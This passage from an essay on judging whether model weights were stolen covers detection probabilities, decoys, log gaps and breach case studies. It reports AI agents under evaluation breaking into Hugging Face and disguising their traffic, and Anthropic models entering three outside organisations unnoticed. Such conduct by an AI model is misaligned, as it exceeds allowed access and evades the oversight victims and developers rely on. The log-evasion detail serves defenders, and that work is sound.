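The frequency of the tests determines how long a gap could go unnoticed. If they occur at random and average one an hour, the chance that none falls within an outage of *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. Sending a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours, and the chance that no test falls within an outage of that length is about 11%. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, an intruder would have to keep the network log switched off for 9.3 days to leave no record of the transfer. On average, more than 200 tests would occur in that time, so the chance of avoiding them all is practically zero. A lab with an egress limit can get much stronger evidence from the same network log.

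The formula assumes the log was either working or not. Tests are less useful against an intruder who can suppress only his own entries before the system calculates a fingerprint. Staff should therefore run the tests through ordinary accounts, so an intruder can't easily tell which activity is a test. Even a complete and unaltered log needs interpretation, since the thief may have used a legitimate account.

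### Decoy files and credentials

Decoys set off alarms that need less interpretation, because no employee or program has any reason to touch them. A decoy file looks like the model's weights but contains useless numbers, and a decoy credential is a password or access key that opens nothing of value. Any use of either is suspicious, so the lab can investigate every one. Anthropic includes decoy systems, known as honeypots, among its monitoring measures but does not describe them.

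A lab would give each decoy file a convincing name and size and put one wherever it stores genuine weights. It would also leave decoy credentials where intruders tend to search, such as in old configuration files. The alarm should go to a system outside the provider, so that an intruder in the provider's systems can't silence it, and staff should trigger it now and then to confirm it works. Staff also have to exclude the decoys from backups and routine scans, which would otherwise set off false alarms.

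An untouched decoy rules out much less than an egress limit that held. Suppose a storage area contains the real weights and four decoys that look identical. An intruder who picks one file at random has a one-in-five chance of avoiding the alarm, and one who copies everything is certain to set it off. But an intruder who has watched which file the servers load doesn't need to guess, nor does an employee who knows about the decoys, and anyone who copies the weights out of a running machine's memory won't come across them. Untouched decoys are therefore decent evidence that a hurried thief didn't take the weights, but they do little to rule out a patient one, who is probably more dangerous.

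Decoys are more useful for shortening an intrusion. If a decoy had exposed Larkfield's intruder after one day instead of nine, a cap of 10 megabits per second would have limited any theft to 108 gigabytes, or about 11% of the weights, instead of 97%.

### Whether "only" is too strong

The design standard can be too strict, because it rules out good evidence that nobody planned. Microsoft's assurance to organisations rested largely on such evidence, which the company had by luck.

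Defenders of the design standard might answer by citing Cloudflare, which used records it was already keeping to narrow the list of code repositories it treated as stolen. They could reasonably count those records as a control built beforehand, but every log is set up before the events it records, so this brings their view much closer to the search standard. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether the company had protected and tested its logs in advance. Defenders of the design standard are right to insist on this protection and testing for weights, because a lab that wrongly announces that its weights are safe may lose its only chance to prepare for their misuse.

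A more practical objection, which Thiergart and colleagues concede, is that their limits on bandwidth may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A lab that accepts such limits could fall behind competitors that do not, so few labs are likely to accept them unless customers or governments require it.

Controls also have exceptions, and engineers under pressure tend to add more. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its own controls as remaining work. After a breach, a lab has to account for each exception that was in force at the time. If Larkfield had lifted its egress limit for one weekend to move data between storage systems, and the intruder had been inside then, Larkfield could no longer use the limit to show that the weights had stayed. It would have to work out what left during those two days from whatever ordinary logs it still had.

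## How much the surviving logs would have shown

Larkfield's ordinary logs from that weekend might contain no sign of a theft. How much this should reassure the lab depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a theft would have left a readable record. The three views first differ on how high this probability must be before a search that finds nothing can count as evidence against a theft.

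### When finding nothing counts as evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He asks how probable an observation would be under each of two hypotheses. The observation favours the hypothesis under which it is more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly.

His main example concerns fossils. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived. Failing to find their fossils is evidence against a shared ancestor, but only slight evidence, because most animals leave no fossil that anyone will find. He also gives the example of a fishing net whose mesh is too wide to catch small fish. A catch without small fish is then no evidence about how many are in the lake.

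The same reasoning applies to a breach. Let *d* be the probability that a search would detect a theft if one had happened. The search will find no signs of theft if nobody took the data, and will still find none with probability 1 − *d* if somebody did. Finding none therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − *d*) in favour of "nobody took it". With *d* at 50% the ratio is 2, which is weak evidence, and with *d* at 99% it is 100, which is strong. With *d* at zero the ratio is 1, and the search provides no evidence either way. If a lab never recorded reads of its files, *d* is very low.

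### From a silent search to a probability of theft

The likelihood ratio measures only how far a search should change someone's mind. To get a probability of theft, investigators also need a starting point. Let *p* be the probability of theft before the search, based on things like who the intruder was and what the stolen account could open. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of theft is

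*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and the search missed it. The denominator adds the chance that no theft happened, which gives the total chance that the search finds nothing.

Suppose investigators put *p* at 20%. The intruder may have been inside for 300 days, but the logs cover only the last 90. If a theft was equally likely on any day, there is a 30% chance that it happened in the period the logs cover. Suppose also that the logs had an 80% chance of recording a theft in that period. Then *d* is 30% × 80%, or 24%.

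Among 1,000 hypothetical intrusions like this one, the intruders take the data in 200. The logs reveal 48 of these thefts and miss 152. Searches also find nothing in the 800 intrusions without a theft, so 952 searches find nothing in total, and 152 of them, or 16%, missed a theft. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the probability of theft only from 20% to 16%. If *d* had been 99%, the logs would have missed just 2 of the 200 thefts, and the probability after such a search would be 2 in 802, or 0.25%.

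| Detection probability | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 24% | 3.8% | 16% | 43% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

In the 300-day case, better recording would hardly have helped. Even if the logs had captured every theft while they were running, *d* would have been only 30% and the answer 15%. Keeping the same imperfect logs for all 300 days would have raised *d* to 80% and brought the answer below 5%.

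The presumption of access is right that a search without logs gives an organisation no grounds for announcing good news, because the probability of theft stays unchanged, as the first row shows. But missing logs don't make a theft more likely either. Whether to treat the data as taken still depends on how much harm would follow from wrongly treating it as taken or wrongly treating it as safe. If those harms justify acting at a 1% probability of theft, as they may for passwords, a search that finds nothing brings a starting probability of 20% below that threshold only if *d* is above 96%.

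### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that a search never raises a false alarm, so investigators always find nothing when nothing was taken. In practice they find many odd-looking events and rule them out one by one. If a search of an account from which nothing was taken had a 10% chance of ending in a false alarm, the answer in the 300-day example would rise only from 16% to 17%. The greater danger is that investigators who are used to false alarms may dismiss a real theft as another one. The State Department alert that caught Storm-0558 had gone off wrongly before.

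It also assumes that investigators notice any record that exists. For two weeks, Okta's staff searched elsewhere while its log contained records of the intruder's downloads. If investigators might overlook a record, *d* has to be reduced accordingly.

The assumption that a theft was equally likely on any day is often wrong, and for ordinary crime it is probably too pessimistic. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a security company's report on its own casework, puts exfiltration about 79 hours after the start of an attack and less than two hours before its detection. Even short logs would cover thefts this close to discovery. If investigators thought that any theft had an 80% chance of falling in the last 90 days of the 300, *d* would be 64% and the answer 8%. But these timings come only from thefts that investigators could date, and some attacks may have been discovered because of the theft.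 A spy who copied a file in the second month and then stayed quiet would not appear in the figures.

The value of *d* also depends on the thief. Suppose the 20% consists of a 15% chance of theft by a hurried criminal, whose theft would show in the logs 95% of the time, and a 5% chance of theft by a patient spy, whose theft would show 24% of the time. If a search of the logs finds nothing, the total chance of theft falls to about 5%, but the spy's share of it rises from a quarter to more than four-fifths. For model weights, the spy is the more worrying of the two.

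Nobody has good data on *p* for model weights. Kutscher's figures for data theft in general are a rough starting point. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, and in 59% of those involving cloud systems. These figures include only detected thefts, so the true rates are probably higher. If *d* averaged 80%, thefts would have occurred in 50% of all the cases, and in one in six of the cases where investigators found no evidence of theft. But many of these intruders were after passwords and information about the network, so the figures overstate the chance that an intruder took any particular file.

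### What the cloud providers record by default

The default settings of the three largest providers in 2025 produced fairly good logs of changes to customers' accounts but almost useless logs of reads of their files.

| Provider | Administrative changes | Reads of individual files in storage |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Recorded; the last 90 days available | Not recorded unless the customer switches the log on |
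| Microsoft Azure | Recorded; kept for 90 days | Not recorded unless the customer sets up collection |
| Google Cloud | Recorded; kept for 400 days | Not recorded unless the customer switches the log on; then kept for 30 days by default |

A lab with Google's default settings could check all 300 days of the example for new accounts or changed permissions. But if someone used an engineer's existing permissions to read the weights, *d* would be zero no matter how long the lab kept its logs. A lab with AWS's or Microsoft's defaults would also lack the administrative record for the first 210 days.

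A lab can change these defaults by turning on read logs, exporting them to its own storage and keeping them for years. A frontier lab with a serious security team very likely does this for its main store of weights. The defaults matter more in places nobody thought about, such as a test account where a researcher left a copy.

### Intrusions that last longer than the logs

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a campaign in which the 300-day example would count as a short stay. Suspected China-linked groups broke into American law firms, technology companies, and suppliers of software and outsourced services. They installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return), mostly on network devices and on the servers that run virtual machines. Many companies leave these devices and servers out of their central logs.

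The intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. In many cases that was longer than the victim kept its logs, so the evidence of how the intruders got in was gone. In several cases they had also removed the backdoor, and investigators knew of it only because it survived in old backups. After one victim had begun investigating, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor, set to stay dormant until a date months in the future.

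The campaign also included a kind of theft that would work well for model weights. Using their control of the management server, the intruders cloned whole virtual machines, including ones that stored passwords, and could then take files from the copies. They never switched the clones on, so the clones' security software never ran. Yoder and colleagues print the log entries from one such episode, in which the cloning began at 03:37 and the intruder had deleted the clone by 04:06. The management server's log recorded the episode in five lines, which are enough for an investigator to reconstruct it to the second. If that log had expired, an investigator would see nothing amiss on the original machine.

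Kutscher adds that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and that some keep them for 360. Endpoint security tools, which watch individual computers, often keep alerts for at least 180 days but keep the detailed activity records behind them for only 7 to 30. The table shows the share of an intrusion that each retention period covers, counting back from discovery. The 122-day column uses the median for espionage cases in 2025. If a theft was equally likely on any day of the intrusion, each share is the highest *d* that logs kept for that period could give.

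| Logs kept for | Share of a 122-day intrusion | Share of a 393-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6% | 2% |
| 30 days | 25% | 8% |
| 90 days | 74% | 23% |
| 180 days | 100% | 46% |
| 360 days | 100% | 92% |

Yoder and colleagues don't give the number of victims behind the BRICKSTORM average, and a few very long intrusions could have raised it. The average also excludes undiscovered intrusions, which could be even longer. Missing logs can make an intrusion look shorter than it was, because investigators can count only from the earliest surviving evidence. Microsoft had this problem with its 30-day logs when it tried to date the start of Storm-0558's access to email.

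BRICKSTORM is also far from typical. Kutscher's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. In about 62% of cases, the victim discovered the intrusion within 30 days, and only about 12% of intrusions lasted more than six months. For a company attacked by ordinary criminals, 90 days of logs will usually reach back to the start of the intrusion. However, the figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, so they probably leave out small incidents and the most successful spies.

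Mandiant could not establish how the intruders got in for 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2025* (2025), which suggests deficient logging as one likely reason among several. The 32% of intrusions that Kutscher attributes to exploits in 2025 is a share of only the cases in which Mandiant identified the way in. Investigators who don't know the entry point may still be able to tell what, if anything, was taken, since the later logs may be complete. But if they don't know when the intrusion started, they can't calculate what share of it their logs cover, and the 300 days in the example becomes a guess.

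Keeping logs for a long time does not help if the entries lack the necessary detail. In one of Mandiant's cases, the victim had a log of outgoing data, but all traffic from part of its network to the cloud appeared to come from a single address. The investigators knew which machines the intruder controlled but could not separate those machines' traffic from the rest, so they could not tell from the log whether the machines had sent anything.

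Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) warns that victims with such gaps may have to assume and disclose a worst-case theft, which is close to the presumption of access. Mandiant sells help with this problem, but it also has more experience than almost anyone with log searches that find nothing.

### How often logs are missing

Sophos also found missing logs in many of the 661 cases in its report, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. Missing logs were the second most common finding, not counting how attackers got in and which tools they used. Sophos doesn't give a percentage, but the first and third most common findings applied to 59% and 29% of cases, so the figure for missing logs lies between those. The most common reason was that no logs were available. Cases in which logs had expired doubled in a year, mainly because of firewalls, which control traffic between a network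 and the internet. Some firewalls kept logs for seven days by default, and others for only 24 hours.

Firewall logs are among the best evidence of data leaving a network, and Sophos's ransomware cases give some idea of how much their absence matters. Investigators confirmed exfiltration in about 50% of these cases. In another 4%, they thought it possible but could not tell, mostly because firewall logs were missing. That share is small, but ransomware gangs make exfiltration unusually easy to confirm. In nearly half of the confirmed cases, the stolen data later appeared in public. A government that stole model weights would not publish them, so investigators would have to rely on the logs alone.

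These figures mostly describe small organisations. About 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half from those with 250 or fewer, so a frontier lab should do much better. But the sample may also understate the problem. More than two-thirds of the cases involved customers who were already paying Sophos to monitor their systems. Sophos also excluded incidents it could not clarify sufficiently, and those with hardly any logs would be among the hardest to clarify.

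An earlier Sophos study found a different main cause of missing logs. Sophos (2023) reported missing telemetry in nearly 42% of cases from January 2022 to mid-2023, and in 82% of those the attackers had disabled or wiped it. Attackers had therefore deliberately interfered with telemetry in about a third of all cases. BQ Prime's *Cybercriminals Disabled Or Wiped Out Telemetry Logs In 82% Of Attacks* gives the sample as 232 cases. This sample and the later one differ too much in size and make-up to establish a trend.

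The cause of a gap affects the formula. A log that expired on schedule would have expired whether or not anyone stole anything, so its absence lowers *d* but doesn't change *p*. A log that the intruder wiped is itself evidence. Some intruders wipe logs to hide their presence without stealing any data, but one who erased the read log for a particular storage area probably did something there. Investigators who find such a gap should raise *p*, and they shouldn't report that the search found nothing.

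### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

Customers can lose logs even if they have turned on all logging and paid to keep the logs for years. On 2 September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software began interrupting log uploads. Microsoft told customers, in a notice quoted by Business Insider, that the problem lasted until 19 September. Mitiga, a cloud security company, says it lasted until 3 October for some services.

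The affected products included several that investigators would rely on. According to Heimdal Security, Microsoft's preliminary review found potential gaps in sign-in and activity logs from Entra (Microsoft's identity service), alerts from Sentinel (its security monitoring product), and diagnostic data that customers send through Azure Monitor. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had reversed the change that caused the "partially incomplete log data" and had notified every affected customer.

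A partial loss can be harder to notice than a complete one, because a log with some entries missing looks much like a log from a quiet fortnight. A customer that investigated a breach in mid-September, before Microsoft's notice arrived, could have searched its sign-in log and found nothing unusual, without knowing that entries were missing.

A 17-day gap in the logs would matter little in a 300-day intrusion, since it would cover less than 6% of the period, but it could cover all of Larkfield's nine-day intrusion.

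Business Insider reported no evidence of cyberattacks stemming from the incident, and Microsoft said that no security compromise was involved. Microsoft's statement is credible because it would know what caused its own bug. The lack of known attacks is much weaker evidence, because the missing entries were some of the records customers would have checked for attacks.

Even a small doubt about whether a log was working greatly changes the result. Suppose a lab puts *p* at 20% and believes its read log would record 99% of thefts. Searching the log and finding nothing should bring the probability of theft down to 0.25%. If there was also a 10% chance that the log had stopped recording without anyone noticing, *d* falls to about 89% and the probability of theft after the same search is 2.7%, more than ten times as high. Beyond a certain point, a lab gains more from checking that its log works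 than from adding detail to it.

The obvious way to check is to plant test events. If a log was dropping 30% of its entries at random, the chance that ten test events would all appear in it is under 3%. To support a *d* of 99%, a lab would need about 300 tests in a row without a miss, which would give it 95% confidence that the log captured at least 99% of such events. At one test an hour, that takes less than two weeks. The result applies only to the routes the staff tested, and only while conditions stay the same.

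Tests can also expose logging gaps that are not caused by a malfunction. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs changed some settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, and did not find the expected entries in Microsoft 365's activity logs. Some of the administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were not being logged. An investigator who relied on the documentation would have set *d* near 100% for all of those actions, when for some of them it was zero.

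### The actor-token flaw

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a way into Microsoft customers' accounts that the customers' own logs would barely have recorded, even if every log worked as designed. The flaw involved actor tokens, undocumented login tokens that Microsoft's services used among themselves to act on behalf of a user. Mollema writes in *One Token to rule them all* that these tokens gave him full access to an older Microsoft interface for the identity data of any tenant, which is a customer's separate area within Microsoft's Entra. He could act there as a global administrator, the most powerful kind of user.

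An attack would have gone through roughly three stages, each leaving a different trace:

1. The attacker requests an actor token from his own tenant. Microsoft did not log such requests, and Mollema points out that any log would have appeared in the attacker's tenant, where the victim couldn't see it.
2. He uses the token to read the victim's list of users and settings. In Mollema's account, quoted by The Stack, this would create no logs in the victim's tenant.
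3. He creates an administrator account or takes over an existing one, and uses it to enter the victim's email or cloud systems. Changes of this sort can leave an entry in the audit log.

The entry in the third stage would have looked odd to anyone who knew what to look for. It combines the display name of a Microsoft service with the username of the person being impersonated, according to *Entra ID Actor Token User Impersonation Abuse*, Elastic's guide to detecting the attack. Elastic warns that some legitimate operations produce the same mismatch. Few customers would have had reason to search for it before Mollema published his findings.

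For a lab with weights in Microsoft's cloud, *d* would therefore have depended on what the intruder did. An intruder who only studied the lab's staff list would have left nothing for the lab to find. Copying the weights would probably have required taking over or creating an account, and the copying might then have appeared in the lab's ordinary file and network logs, if the lab kept them. Those logs would have recorded the activity under an account with valid permissions.

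Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July. According to The Stack's timeline, Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days and added further protections on 6 August. On 4 September Microsoft published it as CVE-2025-55241, with an entry stating that the vulnerability "requires no customer action to resolve". SecurityWeek raised the concern that this wording gives customers a false sense of security. The wording was accurate about the repair, which Microsoft made on its side, but it did not address whether anyone had used the flaw before July. A customer could easily have read it as answering that question too.

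*Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants* (Harris, 2025) reports no indication that anyone ever exploited the flaw. Customers' logs could support very little of that conclusion. Most of the evidence would have to come from Microsoft's internal telemetry, because every forged request went to Microsoft's servers.

In principle, that telemetry could be very good evidence. Investigators can search across all customers at once for tokens requested in one customer's tenant and used in another's, much as Microsoft searched for Storm-0558's forged tokens. The search would need a record of every request to the old interface since the flaw appeared, including where each token came from. Microsoft's two-year retention of identity audit logs would help only if those logs included these requests. If they did, and the flaw was less than two years old, *d* could be close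 to 100%. If Microsoft kept only a few weeks of these requests, finding no sign of abuse would be almost no evidence about earlier years.

Customers could search their own audit logs for the mismatch that Elastic describes. This might reveal an intruder who had changed something in their tenant within the logs' retention period, but not one who had only read data.

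## Whose records and whose word can be trusted

Microsoft's customers could check little about the actor-token flaw themselves, so they had to take the company's word for most of it. This is a common problem after a breach. The breached company usually owns the logs, chooses who examines them and writes the notice, and it also has the most to lose from an unfavorable finding.

The three views also differ on whom to trust. Supporters of the search standard are generally willing to believe a competent company that reports in good faith. Under the presumption of access, the company has to persuade someone outside it. Supporters of the design standard want records that neither the intruder nor the company could secretly change, such as append-only logs whose fingerprints an outsider holds.

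An outside source can expose a company that distorts the truth. It can also correct an honest company whose records failed, but only if the outside source doesn't tend to fail when those records do.

### Two records that fail together

Suppose a lab has a log of file reads and its provider has a record of outgoing traffic, and each would miss 20% of thefts. If the failures are independent, 4% of thefts (20% × 20%) would appear in neither record.

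Now suppose that one theft in ten silences both records, perhaps because the intruder controls an administrator account that can switch off either. Each record still misses 20% of all thefts. Half of those misses come from the thefts that silence both, and the other half from the remaining 90% of thefts, of which each record misses one in nine. The share that both miss is therefore

10% + 90% × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 11%.

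The table extends this to a third record and shows the probability of theft after every record comes up empty, starting from 20%.

| Records searched | Thefts that all miss, if independent | Thefts that all miss, if a tenth silence every record | Probability of theft, if independent | Probability of theft, with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
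| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

With the shared failure, the third record adds almost nothing, and adding more records of the same kind could never bring the missed share below 10%. The lab would do better to find one record that the same intruder could not have reached.

The figure of one in ten is only an illustration, but shared failures are easy to find. A lab's log of file reads in rented storage comes from the provider's software, so an intruder deep in the provider's systems might suppress it along with the provider's records. Two logs with the same 90-day retention period expire together. One team can also read several good logs with the same wrong assumption, as Okta's investigators did. A company's reluctance to find bad news can likewise affect how its staff read every record it holds.

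### Hugging Face and the attacker's own logs

In July 2026, Hugging Face obtained some of its intruders' own logs, which few victims ever get. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the intruders were AI agents OpenAI had been evaluating. The agents worked from a machine that did not belong to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's security staff retrieved the logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion.

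Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, largely from the retrieved logs, and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. The company describes these as the actions it was "able to recover", a sensible qualification because the agents had full control of the outside machine and could have deleted entries there.

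Investigators can also use two logs of the same intrusion to estimate how many actions neither recorded. Suppose the attacker's log contains 900 actions, the victim's contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The attacker's log then includes 90% of the actions in the victim's log. If it also includes 90% of all actions, there were about 1,000. The two logs together contain 980, so about 20 actions are in neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if the same actions tend to be missing from both logs.

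Hugging Face also had trouble reading its logs because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. A company that stopped after the simple scan would have underreported its loss even with complete logs.

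The investigators used AI to decode and sort the actions because there were too many to reconstruct by hand. An outsider checking the work would therefore need the raw logs as well as the finished timeline.

### Verified clean, or no evidence of tampering

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that its software supply chain, meaning its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software), "was verified clean". It said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The later timeline gave more detail.

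| Subject | Disclosure of 16 July | Timeline of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Published packages and container images | Verified clean | Fingerprints match the expected values |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | None affected, apart from access to five datasets |
| Source code | Not mentioned separately | The agents could write to it; a review found no unauthorised changes |
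| An internal database | Access to "a limited set of internal datasets" | The agents read it; no sign of changes or bulk extraction |
| Customer data | Assessment continuing | Access to the five datasets and to records of search queries |

The first row has the best support. Anyone who kept an earlier copy of a package can calculate its fingerprint and compare, so outsiders don't have to rely on Hugging Face's logs or its word. The finding about bulk extraction depends on the company's own network flow records.

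Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not mean that nothing left. This matters a great deal for small secrets, such as the 136 keys in one store the agents got into, which would fit in a short email. Reliable flow records that ruled out a bulk transfer would be much more reassuring for model weights, provided they also covered slow transfers.

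Hugging Face dates its corrections, which makes its account easier to trust. On 30 July, three days after publishing the timeline, it corrected what it had written about other organisations' part in the incident. It also stopped calling the five datasets answer keys for OpenAI's test and said instead that they appeared to be connected with the test.

The timeline was still the victim's own report, and noze listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question. Hugging Face had used outside forensic specialists, but as part of its own investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms followed with technical reports on 26 August.

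### What the other side knew

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face understood the incident from its own records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how they worked out what had happened. Hugging Face did not know whose AI was responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in an internal investigation. OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

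In an even clearer example, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. Anthropic discovered this in a review it carried out with the security company Irregular. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the three organisations said they had not previously detected the activity.

The intruders' operators came forward in these cases because they were AI companies running tests, but a foreign intelligence service would not come forward. Victims of spies can sometimes get the intruders' records through legal process or from an intelligence agency, but a lab can't count on either. The US government used legal process to get the server image that exposed a thirteenth State Department account.

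### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 Anthropic made a negative finding about its own weights, and Cathedral, which had broken in, disputed how serious the breach was. Cathedral was a months-old security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. It had run AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' business software. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

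Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had never reached customers' conversations with its models, its source code or its model weights. The fullest account of its reasons is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's story:

- Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then turned to the business tools.
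- Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.
- Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. That would answer a complaint about taking too much, but not the one about disclosure, because a researcher can take very little and still leave things out of a report.

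If Anthropic is right about the disclosure, it must have records of activity that Cathedral left out, which suggests that its logs are fairly good. But then it can't use Cathedral's report as a second source on where the agents went, and has to rely on those logs alone. The reasons Anthropic gave in public concern how it noticed and stopped the intrusion. They don't include the evidence that would support a finding about weights, such as which routes connect the business systems to the machines that hold the weights.

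Anthropic is probably right that Cathedral did not reach the weights. Cathedral had an incentive to claim that it did. The startup, which has raised $160 million, sells security work to federal agencies, and proof that it could reach a frontier lab's weights would have been excellent advertising. The published descriptions of its draft report contain no such claim, which gives Anthropic's account some independent support.

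Anthropic's other negative finding is less well supported. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company has "no evidence" that anyone else exploited the flaws. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged only some of what Cathedral did, and a careful spy would probably have set off fewer alarms than Cathedral's fast-moving AI agents. Some of the relevant records may belong to the software suppliers, whom neither company has named. Outsiders can't estimate how likely it is that other exploitation would have been detected, because they don't know how long the flaws existed or how far back anyone's logs go.

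Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. This is a qualified outsider's opinion of the break-in, but it was based on one side's draft and doesn't establish what Anthropic's logs contain.

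### What the outside reviewers examined at F5

A company can also ask outsiders to confirm its findings. F5 sells BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect network traffic for many companies and governments. F5 discovered an intrusion in August 2025 and reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the intruder had kept long-term access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP. The intruder had also taken files, according to the filing, including parts of the source code and information about flaws F5 had not yet disclosed.

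F5 also announced several negative findings, for which different people had done the checking.

| Question | Who examined it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone altered the source code or the systems that build the software? | F5, with reviews by NCC Group and IOActive | No evidence of changes |
| Did the source code contain critical flaws? | NCC Group and IOActive | They identified none |
| Had the intruder reached customer, financial or support systems? | Investigators including Mandiant and CrowdStrike | No evidence of access |

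F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* fairly cites the two security firms' reviews as validating the company's assessment that nobody had modified its software. CyberScoop adds that NCC Group had found no malicious code or backdoors "thus far", so the firm was still conducting its review when F5 quoted it.

The two firms could check the source code for tampering without relying on F5's logs. To investigate theft, F5 relied on an analysis of available logs, according to TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the intruder had been inside for more than a year, using the BRICKSTORM backdoor. The available logs may cover only a small part of that period or nearly all of it.

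In a carefully worded filing, F5 said that it had no evidence of "access to, or exfiltration of" data from the customer and financial systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A customer who sees four respected names in an announcement could wrongly assume that all four checked everything.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that there was "currently no indication" of any effect on customers' networks. The statement would be useful independent evidence if it came from the agency's own monitoring. If the agency was repeating what F5 had told it, the statement added no evidence beyond F5's own account.

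F5 chose its reviewers, and it had also begun working with CrowdStrike to offer CrowdStrike's security tools to F5 customers. This doesn't make the findings wrong. Forensic firms want a reputation for accuracy, and a breached company almost always has to choose someone. But whoever chooses the reviewers usually also sets the questions, so an accurate review may still not address the question that matters to customers.

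### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

Two frontier labs have recently given outside evaluators a more permanent role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

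Neither arrangement appears to cover security forensics. All four organisations are known for studying how models behave or how they work inside, and reconstructing an intrusion from disk images and network records takes different skills. METR comes closest, because OpenAI had planned for it and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to assess the Hugging Face incident. They are presumably the two firms that published reports in August. But the intruders in that incident were AI agents, so experts on model behaviour could clearly contribute. Such experts would have less to offer if a human spy had copied a file.

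People with access like this could still help others decide whose word to trust. An outsider who worked inside Microsoft, read its internal discussions and had the right to publish might have corrected its account of the crash dump months sooner. For an outsider to do the same after a theft of weights, their agreed scope would have to include security incidents, and the lab could not treat the existence of a breach as confidential.

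Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the agreement, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Why investigators may never write a report

An outsider judging a negative finding would start with the investigators' written report, which should list the records they searched and the gaps they found. But lawyers often have good reasons to make sure no such report exists.

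In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Breached companies therefore often have their law firm hire the forensic investigators. If customers sue, the company can argue that the investigators were helping the lawyers and that it doesn't have to hand over their work.

Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied the effects of this in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, and found that lawyers often:

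- tell investigators not to recommend security improvements to the client;
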